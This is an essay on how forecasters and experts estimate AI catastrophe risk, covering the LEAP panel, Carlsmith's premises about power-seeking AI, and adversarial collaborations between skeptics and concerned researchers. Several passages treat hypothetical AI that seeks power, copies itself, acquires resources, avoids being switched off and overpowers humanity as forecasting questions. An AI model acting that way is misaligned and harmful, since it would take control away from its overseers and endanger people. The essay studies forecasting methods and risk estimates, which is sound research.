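These percentages do not apply to estimates of catastrophe. On a yes-or-no question, an expert gives only one probability, so the answer "1 percent" could come from someone who has studied the matter for years or from someone who has no idea.

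The written reasons help with this problem. Panelists wrote 1.7 million words in the first three waves, more than 600,000 of them from experts and superforecasters. One expert felt torn between thinking AI is overhyped and thinking people cling to the idea that intelligence must have biological roots. None of the forecasting questions covered that idea, so the panel would not have recorded it without the written reasons.

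Sorting the panel by profession would do little to separate AI skeptics from believers. *Introducing LEAP* compares the four professions in pairs on every question about AI progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8 percent) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5 percent. Experts disagree widely within each profession, so an organizer can't get a balanced mix of beliefs by inviting equal numbers from each one. The institute also plans to look for schools of thought among the forecasters, which would be far more useful than profession for telling skeptics apart.

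### Catastrophe if progress is slow or rapid

In Wave 9, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The XPT used the same threshold for a catastrophe, so the table includes its 2022 medians.

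| Median chance of a catastrophe from AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| XPT superforecasters, no assumption | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| XPT AI experts, no assumption | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

Ingrid and Omar would give almost the same estimate if asked to assume slow progress. If asked to assume rapid progress, Ingrid would raise her estimate sharply, because her only reason for optimism is that she expects progress to be slow, while Omar would barely change his. A low estimate under rapid progress therefore indicates that the expert thinks the risk is overstated. An expert who is optimistic only because they expect slow progress would give a low estimate when no pace is specified, but possibly a high one when told to assume rapid progress.

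In the table, LEAP's experts gave nearly the same figures for slow progress as the XPT's superforecasters gave with no assumption, and their figures for rapid progress resemble those of the XPT's AI experts. Most of the gap between the two XPT groups remained when both assumed AGI, so the resemblance is probably a coincidence and doesn't show that the groups simply expected different speeds of progress.

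The medians also don't show how many experts hold each view. The 10 percent median for rapid progress could come from a panel where everyone answered about 10 percent, or from one where 51 percent answered 10 percent and 49 percent answered 0.1 percent. The first panel would include no strong adherents of the overstated-risk view, while almost half of the second would hold it.

The institute's finding that rapid progress makes the risk five times as high does not show what position any individual holds. A skeptic who answered 0.1 percent for slow progress and 0.5 percent for rapid progress would also show a fivefold increase. To reveal individual positions, the organizers would have to publish each person's two answers together. They already have these pairs, and they made a similar calculation when they divided each person's estimate of the risk from AI by their estimate of the risk of a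 catastrophe from any cause. The median share due to AI was 67 percent with rapid progress and roughly 30 percent with slow progress.

Even those pairs would need careful reading, because the scenarios only describe AI in 2030. Someone who assumes slow progress until then may still expect capable AI in 2060, and the 2 percent for 2100 includes that later danger. The rapid scenario also combines capable AI with very little time for policy and society to adapt, which optimists and pessimists both gave as a reason that fast progress is dangerous. An expert who gives 10 percent for rapid progress might give 2 percent for the same AI if it arrived 30 years later, so the answer for rapid progress isn't quite *c*.

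The forecasters' written reasons explain some of the remaining disagreement. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act before anything could kill a tenth of humanity, which is a version of the overstated-risk view. Others disagreed about what counts as an AI catastrophe. Those who attributed most of the total risk to AI thought it was becoming part of nearly every route to disaster. Two experts who expect an epidemic with the same death toll could therefore give very different estimates of the risk from AI.

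Forecasters who doubted the largest catastrophes often expected smaller ones. The median superforecaster gave a 70 percent chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave 62 percent, and the median member of the public 35 percent. They most often had in mind cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure.

Wave 9 also asked about harms other than mass death, so a harm critic could give high figures for those and a low one for mass death. If progress is rapid, the median expert gave a roughly 25 percent chance that two of eight large democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. The median forecast for cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 was $46 billion under slow progress and $70 billion under rapid progress.

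### Whether AGI will come, and when

In Wave 8, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the institute split the AGI question in two. Panelists first gave the probability that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then assumed that this agreement will occur and estimated when. The question defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system can cost at most five times as much as human labor.

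In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming AGI does arrive by then, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80 percent, and their median year was 2047.

Shortening this to "experts expect AGI by 2050" would leave out the 20 percent chance that AGI doesn't come this century. An expert who gave exactly the median answers would put the chance of AGI at 40 percent by 2050 (80 percent of 50 percent) and 60 percent by 2065, so her estimate would pass 50 percent sometime between those years.

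Asking separately whether and when AGI will come avoids a problem in Grace's survey, where a minority who answered "never" can make the combined date late. In Wave 8, someone who thinks AGI is impossible gives a low probability and has less effect on the dates. But as in Grace's survey, a question with a deadline can't distinguish Jaeger from someone who expects AGI in 2150.

The same wave included a question about the factors that will enable or block AGI by 2040, which could separate these kinds of skepticism. Jaeger would presumably name something that computers cannot do at all. A person with the slow-progress view might name costs, energy or a missing research breakthrough, and someone else might name regulation. The institute left the answers out of its published highlights, although the answers reveal more about the kinds of skepticism than the median year does. They would be most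 useful next to each person's risk estimate under rapid progress.

Because LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, it can also show whether they change their minds. In the summer of 2025 and again in Wave 8, panelists predicted AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

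The average rise was small partly because people moved in both directions. Fifteen percent of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, 11 percent lowered it by more than one, and the rest moved by one level or less. The scale measures only how large AI's impact will be, so a person who expects AI to cure most diseases and a person who expects it to kill everyone could both choose level 10. A rise on the scale suggests that fewer panelists expect slow progress, but not that more are worried.

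### No option for stagnation

In Wave 1, panelists answered a question about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. Yarrow Bouchard criticized the question in November 2025 in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. Even in the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. It can also resolve most customer complaints and write a song as good as a major label's, and household robots can load a dishwasher. Bouchard called this AGI or nearly AGI, and suggested that in the slowest scenario progress should more or less stop.

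Connacher Murphy, one of the paper's authors, replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so anything slower would still fit the slow scenario best. More scenarios would have made the survey longer, and other questions allowed for much lower expectations. Some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, added that panelists hadn't treated the slow scenario as a high bar, since on average they expected only 28 percent of the panel to choose it. Bouchard objected that nobody can detect an effect of wording from a single version of a question, so the institute would have to give part of the panel another version.

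AI progress has since weakened one part of the criticism. The results of 2026 show that the slow scenario was not too ambitious for software and research.

Because there was no option for stagnation, people who expected AI to stop improving, whether because they thought computers had reached their limit or because they expected investment to dry up, had to choose the same scenario as people who expected steady, useful progress. A count of the "slow" answers would therefore combine a strong form of skepticism with a mild one. The slow scenario in Wave 9 has the same drawback, since people who expect stagnation can't use it to say how dangerous a stagnant world would be.

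The institute also misreported what the panelists had forecast. It first said that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid progress and a 28 percent chance of slow progress, but panelists had predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. That percentage can differ from the probability that the scenario happens. Suppose Ana thinks rapid progress is 23 percent likely and expects the whole panel to identify the correct scenario. Her best guess for the average share is 23 percent. Ben is certain that progress won't be rapid but expects 23 percent of panelists to say it was, so he gives the same answer.

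The blogger titotal, following up on Bouchard's point, suspected that many panelists had misread the question, which came with three and a half pages of text. The superforecaster David Mathers admitted that he had misread it. Nobody can tell which respondents were predicting votes and which were giving the probability of rapid progress.

The institute defended the format because, even if people disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, the organizers will be able to count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. Karger also thought it useful to separate a stubborn person's own view from their prediction about the panel. He argued that the error did not greatly affect the paper's main findings. By December 2, 2025, the institute had corrected the paper, which now reports that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose rapid progress.

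Titotal proposed asking for the probability of each scenario directly and adding questions about the panel's votes that the organizers can score. This would distinguish Ana from Ben. It would also give each person's own probability of rapid progress, which analysts need to combine the Wave 9 risk estimates into a total. Multiplying the 23 percent by the 10 percent risk under rapid progress would be meaningless.

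### A forecast that came true early

LEAP's experts also predicted when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. Only one had been solved at the time of the survey, which ran from August 18 to September 15, 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 10 percent chance by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium problem about the distribution of prime numbers.

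The 60 percent forecast for 2040 was on the right side of 50 percent, but the event came 14 years before the deadline. Its squared-error score, where lower is better, is 0.16. Experts in the bottom tenth, who gave 10 percent or less for 2040, score at least 0.81, and those in the top tenth, who gave at least 95 percent, score 0.0025 or less. The 10 percent forecast for 2027 was much less accurate. A single error of this size would prove little, since one in ten events with a 10 percent probability should happen. But the XPT's participants had also badly underestimated AI's mathematical ability, so forecasters as a group seem to have expected slower progress in this field than occurred.

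The experts' written reasons show which beliefs failed. Some experts with low forecasts wrote that the problems need deep conceptual breakthroughs that AI cannot produce or substantially help with, and the proof is strong evidence against that view. Others wrote that language models alone would not be enough and that AI would need an entirely new architecture. Whether they were wrong depends on how the successful system works. Several pointed out that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, but that base rate is of little use for forecasting once a new kind of problem solver exists.

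Another reason for a low forecast was the prize's waiting period. The Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after a solution's publication before it awards a prize, and many forecasters thought this made the 2027 date nearly impossible to meet. If LEAP's question requires the prize itself, the official answer for 2027 could still be "no" even if AI had produced a solution. A person who answered 1 percent because of the waiting period would then get an excellent score, but so would an expert who gave the same answer because they wrongly thought AI incapable of the mathematics, so accuracy prizes can't distinguish the two.

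### Questions that would change a forecast

Every scenario in LEAP comes from the organizers, who may not know which events would change an expert's mind. From May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried letting experts choose the events. *Conditional Trees* describes the method. An expert draws a simplified diagram of events that would make an AI catastrophe more or less likely, and each branch shows how the probability changes if an event does or doesn't happen. Interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters produced 75 questions.

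The researchers then measured how informative each question was about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Suppose somebody thinks extinction is 2 percent likely and considers two questions. The first has a 10 percent chance of a "yes", which would raise her estimate to 11 percent, while a "no" would lower it to 1 percent. On average, the answer would move her estimate by 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 percentage points. The second has a 50 percent chance of a "yes", and either answer would move her estimate by only 0.2 points, to 2.2 or 1.8 percent. By this simple measure, the first question is nine times as informative.

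The institute also compared the new questions from the trees with existing AI questions from two forecasting websites, using conditional forecasts from eight superforecasters. On average, the new questions that resolve in 2030 were nine times as informative as the existing ones.

Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) includes four of the most informative questions. For each possible outcome of each question, anyone can forecast the chance that AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people. One question is whether revenue from deep learning, the technology behind current AI, will double every two years from 2023 to 2030. Another is whether somebody will shut down an AI system before 2050 because it sought power.

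People with different doubts should respond differently to these events. Fast revenue growth would affect Ingrid's forecast because it suggests that capable AI is getting closer. Omar already expects capable AI, but his forecast would change if a system sought power. Conditional forecasts on both events could therefore distinguish their doubts without asking either of them to imagine AGI. The revenue question may soon provide a test. According to Epoch AI, the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew from around $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion during 2025, though these companies are only part of the market.

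The ninefold figure is based on eight superforecasters, most of whom saw little risk from AI. The answer to a question may change their forecasts a lot but barely change a concerned expert's. An organizer who wanted to separate the skeptics would have to calculate each question's value for each person and look for questions whose answers would change one group's forecasts but not the other's.

### Carlsmith's argument, step by step

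In *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divides the case for worry into successive premises about what he calls APS systems. These systems have advanced capabilities, make plans and understand how power over people would help them. Hadshar lists Carlsmith's probabilities for the first four premises, with a deadline of 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

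| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do enormous damage, such as more than $1 trillion | 65% | 13.5% |

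He put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 5 percent, which implies roughly a 37 percent chance that damage on this scale would become one. Dividing the 5 percent by the 65 percent he gave the first premise yields 7.7 percent, his implied estimate of the risk if APS systems become possible. That is slightly above the 6 percent that the XPT's AI experts gave for extinction assuming AGI, and far above the superforecasters' 1 percent, though existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction.

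Answers to these premises would distinguish several kinds of skeptic. Jaeger would reject the first premise if he thinks algorithms cannot have such abilities. LeCun could accept it and reject the third, because he thinks engineers have no reason to build in a desire for power. Two people who reach the same total of 0.5 percent might therefore disagree about every premise. Harm critics and people who refuse to quantify the risk would still be hard to identify, since no premise concerns public attention or whether anyone can know these probabilities.

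Good Judgment, the company that keeps the list of superforecasters, had a group of them review Carlsmith's report and estimate the probability of its premises. It also asked them three questions about when AGI will arrive and one about the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, with links to the written reviews and a spreadsheet of each forecaster's probabilities. Analysts can therefore multiply each forecaster's estimates, which avoids the error of multiplying medians, and compare the product with the same forecaster's direct estimate of catastrophe.

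A large difference between the two would suggest that the list of premises had influenced the answers. One reviewer of Carlsmith's report, who put the risk above 77 percent, worried about this. The reviewer thought survival needs many things to go right, so the argument for survival should be the one with a long list of premises. An organizer could test the objection by giving half the forecasters Carlsmith's premises and the other half a list of the steps that survival requires.

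## Adversarial collaborations between skeptics and the concerned

A list of premises can show where two people disagree, but an adversarial collaboration makes them talk to each other. In the spring of 2023, 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk spent eight weeks trying to find out why.

### Where the method comes from

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman made adversarial collaboration popular. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) applied the method to a common error. People often judge it more likely that a woman is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig claimed that the error disappears when researchers ask about numbers of people instead of probabilities, and that some participants had misread the word "and". Kahneman disagreed with some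 of his predictions, so the two agreed on experiments to settle the matter, with Mellers as arbiter. Asking about numbers did not by itself remove the error, whichever wording they used.

The three thought they had invented a new way to resolve scientific disputes. Four months later, *Erratum* (2001) credited Edwin Locke and two "antagonists", Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, with a similar, earlier collaboration.

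The rules vary, but both sides usually commit to a test before anyone sees the data, register the plan publicly and let a neutral arbiter handle disputes about the design. In a Big Think talk, *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman says the first step is to find out what the two sides agree on, and that they may write up the results "in two voices".

Both sides also have to make a prediction about the test's result. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from a collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, warns that searching for such tests can lead to compromise experiments that address only a peripheral part of each theory. The problem is worse for AI catastrophe, because no experiment can show in advance whether one will happen by 2100.

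### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute adapted adversarial collaboration. Participants looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030, in place of an experiment, and each person forecast how the answers would change their estimate of the risk.

The institute recruited 11 "skeptics" who had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent in the XPT and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers with knowledge of AI, whom the institute expected to put the probability of an existential catastrophe above 10 percent. It found many of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

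An existential catastrophe here meant human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which, for at least a million years, either the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below 1 million. Such a collapse had to begin before 2100 to count.

From April 1 to May 31, 2023, participants debated on an online forum and had a video call with someone from the other side every two weeks. They and the organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising questions and about an hour on each of four. The median skeptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

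| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The skeptics' median estimate rose slightly, while their mean fell slightly. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but the debate probably caused little of this change. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said they had been encouraged by how governments and the public were responding to AI risk. Only one cited evidence, having learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived.

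The journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. Its subtitle is "Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration". The 2024 report's subtitle had "potential and pitfalls" instead of "limits".

### Did they understand each other?

The institute organized its findings around four hypotheses about why the two groups disagree. One was that they had never properly engaged with each other's arguments. Some readers of the XPT results had suspected this of the superforecasters, and others thought the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them.

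To test this, the organizers asked everyone at the end to name the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants knew that skeptics think it would be hard to kill everyone and distrust long theoretical arguments with little evidence. The skeptics knew that the concerned group considers alignment an unsolved problem and expects competition to make AI companies careless. The groups differed on precaution, the idea that even an unlikely disaster deserves attention if it would be terrible enough. Skeptics were much more likely to name it as a strong argument for concern.

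This is good evidence that participants knew the other side's arguments. It is weaker evidence that they all understood those arguments in depth, because a person can list three arguments without seeing why anyone finds them convincing. Some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them.

### How to measure a crux

Another hypothesis was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. To test it, the institute needed to measure how much the answer to each question would matter.

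The *value of information* is the amount a person expects to learn about the main question from the answer to a crux. Call the catastrophe U and a "yes" on the crux C. The measure starts from the person's uncertainty about U, which is zero if her probability is 0 or 100 percent and greatest if it is 50 percent. For a probability *p*, with logarithms to base 10, the uncertainty is

H(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

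The value of information is how far she expects this uncertainty to fall:

VOI = H(P(U)) − P(C) × H(P(U | C)) − P(not C) × H(P(U | not C))

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the size of their results with a concerned participant who gives catastrophe a 25 percent chance. She thinks a certain crux has a 20 percent chance of resolving "yes". A "yes" would lower her estimate of catastrophe to 6.2 percent, and a "no" would raise it to 29.7 percent. These estimates are consistent, because 20 percent of 6.2 plus 80 percent of 29.7 is 25.

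Her uncertainty is 0.244 now. A "yes" would lower it to 0.101, and a "no" would raise it to 0.264 because her new estimate of 29.7 percent would be closer to 50 percent than her current one. On average it would be 0.2 × 0.101 + 0.8 × 0.264, or about 0.231. Learning the answer to the crux would therefore reduce her uncertainty by 0.013 on average, about 5 percent of the reduction she would get from learning whether the catastrophe will happen.

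The most informative question in the set was worth about this much for the median concerned participant and 9.5 percent for the median skeptic. The institute used logarithms so that changes in small probabilities would count, because it thinks a change from 0.1 to 0.2 percent is often more significant than one from 15 to 18 percent.

Many questions had no value for individual participants. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the project's public data, a skeptic with the alias Eve put the risk at 3 percent. On one question, she put the chance of severe cyberattacks that rely on AI at 15 percent, but her estimate of the risk would still be 3 percent if they happened. Six questions had no value for the median person in either group. They included whether the US economy will grow by an average of 4 percent a year until 2030, and whether the government will require tests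 of AI systems before release.

The *value of discrimination* measures how much closer two people should expect their views to be once they know the answer to a question. It is negative if they should expect their views to be further apart. The institute calculated it for all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant.

### Why the best crux closed so little of the gap

The question that did most to bring pairs together was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can make plans to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off in the real world. It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 pairs.

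The institute's headline result comes from a typical pair, a skeptic called Blake and a concerned participant called Yael:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of a "yes" | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk estimate after a "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk estimate after a "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A "yes" would push them further apart, because it would make Yael much more worried but barely affect Blake. They would converge only after a "no", because years of progress without these abilities would reassure Yael a little. The institute combined their forecasts of a "yes" into a single figure of 22 percent, using the geometric mean of odds. Weighting the two gaps by 22 and 78 percent gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than before. On the institute's logarithmic measure, the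 crux closes 5.35 percent of the disagreement.

A small number is mathematically expected because a consistent person's estimate today is already the average of the estimates she expects to have after learning the answer. If two people think a "yes" equally likely, and the same one is more worried in either case, the average gap afterward equals their current gap. They can expect to converge in percentage points only if they disagree about how likely the crux is. Yael's average falls because the combined 22 percent is lower than her own 31.5.

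Other pairs disagreed much more on this point. A skeptic called Flint gave the METR question a 1 percent chance of a "yes", and a concerned participant called Riley gave it 55 percent. The question would close 23 percent of their disagreement.

An excellent crux is therefore an event that two people consider unequally likely but would interpret in the same way. Suppose a concerned colleague agrees with Ingrid that capable AI would bring a 50 percent chance of catastrophe, but considers its arrival by 2100 far more likely, at 80 percent. Ingrid's total estimate is 1 percent and the colleague's is 40 percent, but the arrival of capable AI would close the gap, since both would then say 50 percent. Omar also considers capable AI 80 percent likely but trusts the safeguards, so its arrival would widen his gap with the colleague from 39 to almost 49 points.

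In the project, milestones in AI ability were mostly poor cruxes, as one would expect if most of the skeptics resembled Omar. One question was whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. The median skeptic thought this 20 percent likely, compared with 10 percent for the median concerned participant. In 2023, the participants forecast that a "yes" would leave the median skeptic's risk estimate at 0.12 percent and the median concerned participant's at 20 percent, so AI's mathematical results in 2026 should hardly have changed the dispute.

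These forecasts deserve some caution, because people evidently don't know very well how they would react to events they have barely imagined. The institute asked twice about a scenario in which AI kills people in two separate events, the later one larger. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said this would raise the risk to 37 percent. After an hour's thought, the median was 17 percent, which was below the group's starting estimate, and individual answers included 6 and 90 percent.

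### The same AI, four centuries apart

Despite their label, these skeptics expected powerful AI to arrive. They gave a median chance of 90 percent that AI will exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100, compared with 88 percent for the concerned group.

Someone who held both of the skeptics' medians would therefore put the chance of an existential catastrophe, given such AI, at no more than about 0.13 percent (0.12 divided by 0.9). The same calculation for the concerned group gives at most about 23 percent. Almost all of the difference between the groups comes from their views on what happens after powerful AI exists.

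The institute's third hypothesis was that the two groups disagree about the long run. It asked participants when AI will have displaced humans as the main force that determines the future and have at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median concerned participant said 2045. The median skeptic said 2450, and three of the 11 skeptics said it would never happen.

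Skeptics gave several reasons for the delay. AI that does most cognitive work might still need people for many important tasks, just as self-driving cars have needed them. AI could take much longer to develop physical abilities than mental ones, and it would need physical abilities to gain power over resources. Some expected useful training data to run out. Powerful AI might also stay unused because it costs too much or societies decide against it. The median skeptic gave a 20.4 percent chance that powerful AI will exist by 2100 without being widely deployed, compared with 4 percent for the median concerned participant.

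The skeptics expected AI that beats people at most cognitive work to come soon, but many expected AI that can overpower humanity to come centuries later. They therefore held the overstated-risk view if "capable AI" means the first kind, and many also held the slow-progress view if it means the second. A survey limited to when "human-level AI" will arrive would miss the forecast about AI that can overpower humanity.

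The date 2450 is hard to interpret. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project asked whether humans would count as displaced if they followed the advice of AI systems that really served their interests, or if they gradually turned themselves into AIs. Some participants said that displacement need not be bad. "Never" is also ambiguous, since someone could give this answer because they think machines can't become that powerful or because they think people will always control them.

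At a participant's suggestion, the institute also asked about severe outcomes short of an existential catastrophe. The set included extinction, a halving of the human population, and average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale, all caused by AI.

| Median chance of at least one severe outcome | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
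| Between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None before 3023 | 70% | 60% |

(The columns don't add up to 100 percent because each figure is a separate median.) Over the thousand years, the skeptics put the chance of a severe outcome at 30 percent and the concerned group put it at 40 percent. A survey with that deadline and list of outcomes would have found almost no difference between the groups.

The agreement is only partial. Concerned participants apparently expect the transition to powerful AI to go well or badly within decades, with little danger afterward, while the skeptics expect the danger to last for centuries. Nobody has shown any skill at forecasting as far ahead as the year 3023. The skeptics weren't relaxed about AI, and they gave a higher chance than the concerned group (4 percent against 2) that misuse of AI will cause a large drop in human well-being by 2100. The widest disagreement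 was about AI deliberately wiping out humanity this century, which the median concerned participant considered 12 percent likely and the median skeptic 0.02 percent.

A less extreme definition of catastrophe narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The skeptics' median probability that AI kills more than 60 percent of humanity before 2100 was 1 percent, and the concerned group's was 32 percent. The two groups therefore disagree about more than whether a few people in remote places would survive.

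### Which skeptics took part

Several skeptics disliked being called skeptics. One called a 1 percent risk high, and Blake claimed to be "risk concerned" despite giving a much lower estimate than the concerned group. Another thought governments should respond the same way to a 1 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity as to a 25 percent chance.

The group consisted mainly of people who expected powerful AI this century and doubted that it would destroy humanity by 2100. At least six of the 11 must have given powerful AI a chance of 90 percent or more, so anyone with the biological-requirement view would have been in the minority. One skeptic, Gus, thought AI would need new conceptual breakthroughs to become sentient. But Gus doubted only that superintelligence is inevitable by 2100, which is a much weaker claim than that it is impossible.

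Harm critics had little reason to take part. The organizers selected skeptics by their estimate of extinction risk and how well they explained it, then asked them to look for events that would change that estimate. None of the cruxes was whether talk of extinction draws attention away from other damage. A person who refuses to quantify the risk could not have taken part without abandoning that position, since every participant had to give dozens of probabilities. Gus came closest to it, calling long-term forecasts of this kind very unreliable but making them anyway.

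The project therefore provides strong evidence about skeptical superforecasters but little about most of the people newspapers call AI skeptics. For example, its results don't suggest that a debate with Jaeger would change views as little. He and a concerned researcher might find a good crux in some task that he thinks no algorithm can do.

### Why the gap stayed open

An ordinary adversarial collaboration ends with an experiment whose result both sides see. In this one, the cruxes don't resolve until 2030, so participants had only arguments to go on, many of which they had probably heard before. That may be enough to explain why so few people changed their minds in two months. Among the concerned, outside news changed more minds than the debate did.

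It doesn't explain why they expected to move so little by 2030. This is partly because 70 years of the forecast will still remain. The skeptics' low starting point also limits how far they can expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently see more than a 10 percent chance of later putting it at 1 percent. But a later deadline doesn't necessarily make a better crux. One question was whether the world economy will grow by more than 15 percent in any year before 2070. For the median concerned participant, it was more informative than any of the 2030 cruxes, but it was also among the questions that would widen the typical gap the most.

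The institute's fourth hypothesis was that the groups have different worldviews, and its researchers saw signs of this throughout. Skeptics began by observing that the world usually changes slowly. They then listed the steps that must all go wrong for humanity to die out, and multiplied the probabilities. Concerned participants began with the many species that died out after a more intelligent one arrived, and listed the steps that must all go right for humanity to survive. Teshi, a concerned participant, called these styles "default-success" and "default-failure". Carlsmith's most worried reviewer had objected to his list of premises on similar grounds.

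This describes the disagreement well but doesn't yet explain it. Rosenberg and colleagues say they don't know why some people trust arguments with several steps of logic and others trust historical precedent. It would help to know whether the same people divide the same way over a subject unrelated to AI, and the institute has suggested such a study.

Social influence is also possible. For each group, the most informative question that resolves by 2030 was whether its own experts would change their minds. The concerned participants would become much less worried if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their risk estimates. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered this question would not change their estimate. The skeptics cared most about whether superforecasters would become more worried. The institute thinks participants were probably treating a change of mind by people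 they trust as a sign of new evidence, which would be sensible. The data fit deference to friends and colleagues just as well. Showing participants the evidence without saying who had found it persuasive could help distinguish the two explanations.

Finally, each group may have combined people with very different views. At the end of the project, the highest skeptical estimate was 20,000 times the lowest, whereas the concerned group's median was only about 170 times the skeptics'. People in the same group also disagreed about how an event would change the risk. Among the concerned, six thought that very fast economic growth would make catastrophe less likely, for instance because it would show that people can control powerful AI, and five thought it would make catastrophe more likely. Of the skeptics, two would worry less, five would worry more and four wouldn't change their estimates. Rosenberg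 and colleagues acknowledge that they were probably measuring many sets of views rather than two.

The data support this last explanation most directly, and it matters for how people use the 5 percent figure. A crux that is nearly useless for the median pair may be very good for a particular pair, as the METR question is for Flint and Riley. But poor grouping can't explain everything, because it would not stop an individual from changing her mind. The lack of new evidence better explains why individuals held to their views. A future project could address both problems by matching participants on their answers for *a* and *c* and choosing some cruxes that resolve before the project ends.

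### Who changes their mind

Adversarial collaborations in other fields rarely end with one side conceding either. "People don't change their minds," Kahneman said in a lecture for the website Edge. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 projects. About 34 percent reported that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24 percent reported no change and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer. One participant thought that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Nobody said the results had favored their opponent.

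These scholars had all finished or nearly finished their projects, so the sample excludes those who gave up in anger. They were also describing their own open-mindedness from memory. Even so, small changes of view seem normal in adversarial collaborations, including when there is an experiment to examine. The Forecasting Research Institute's result is therefore only weak evidence that views on AI risk are unusually hard to change.

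Less informed people may change their minds more easily. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and then the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event. Respondents estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded.

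| How much they had heard about the arguments before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

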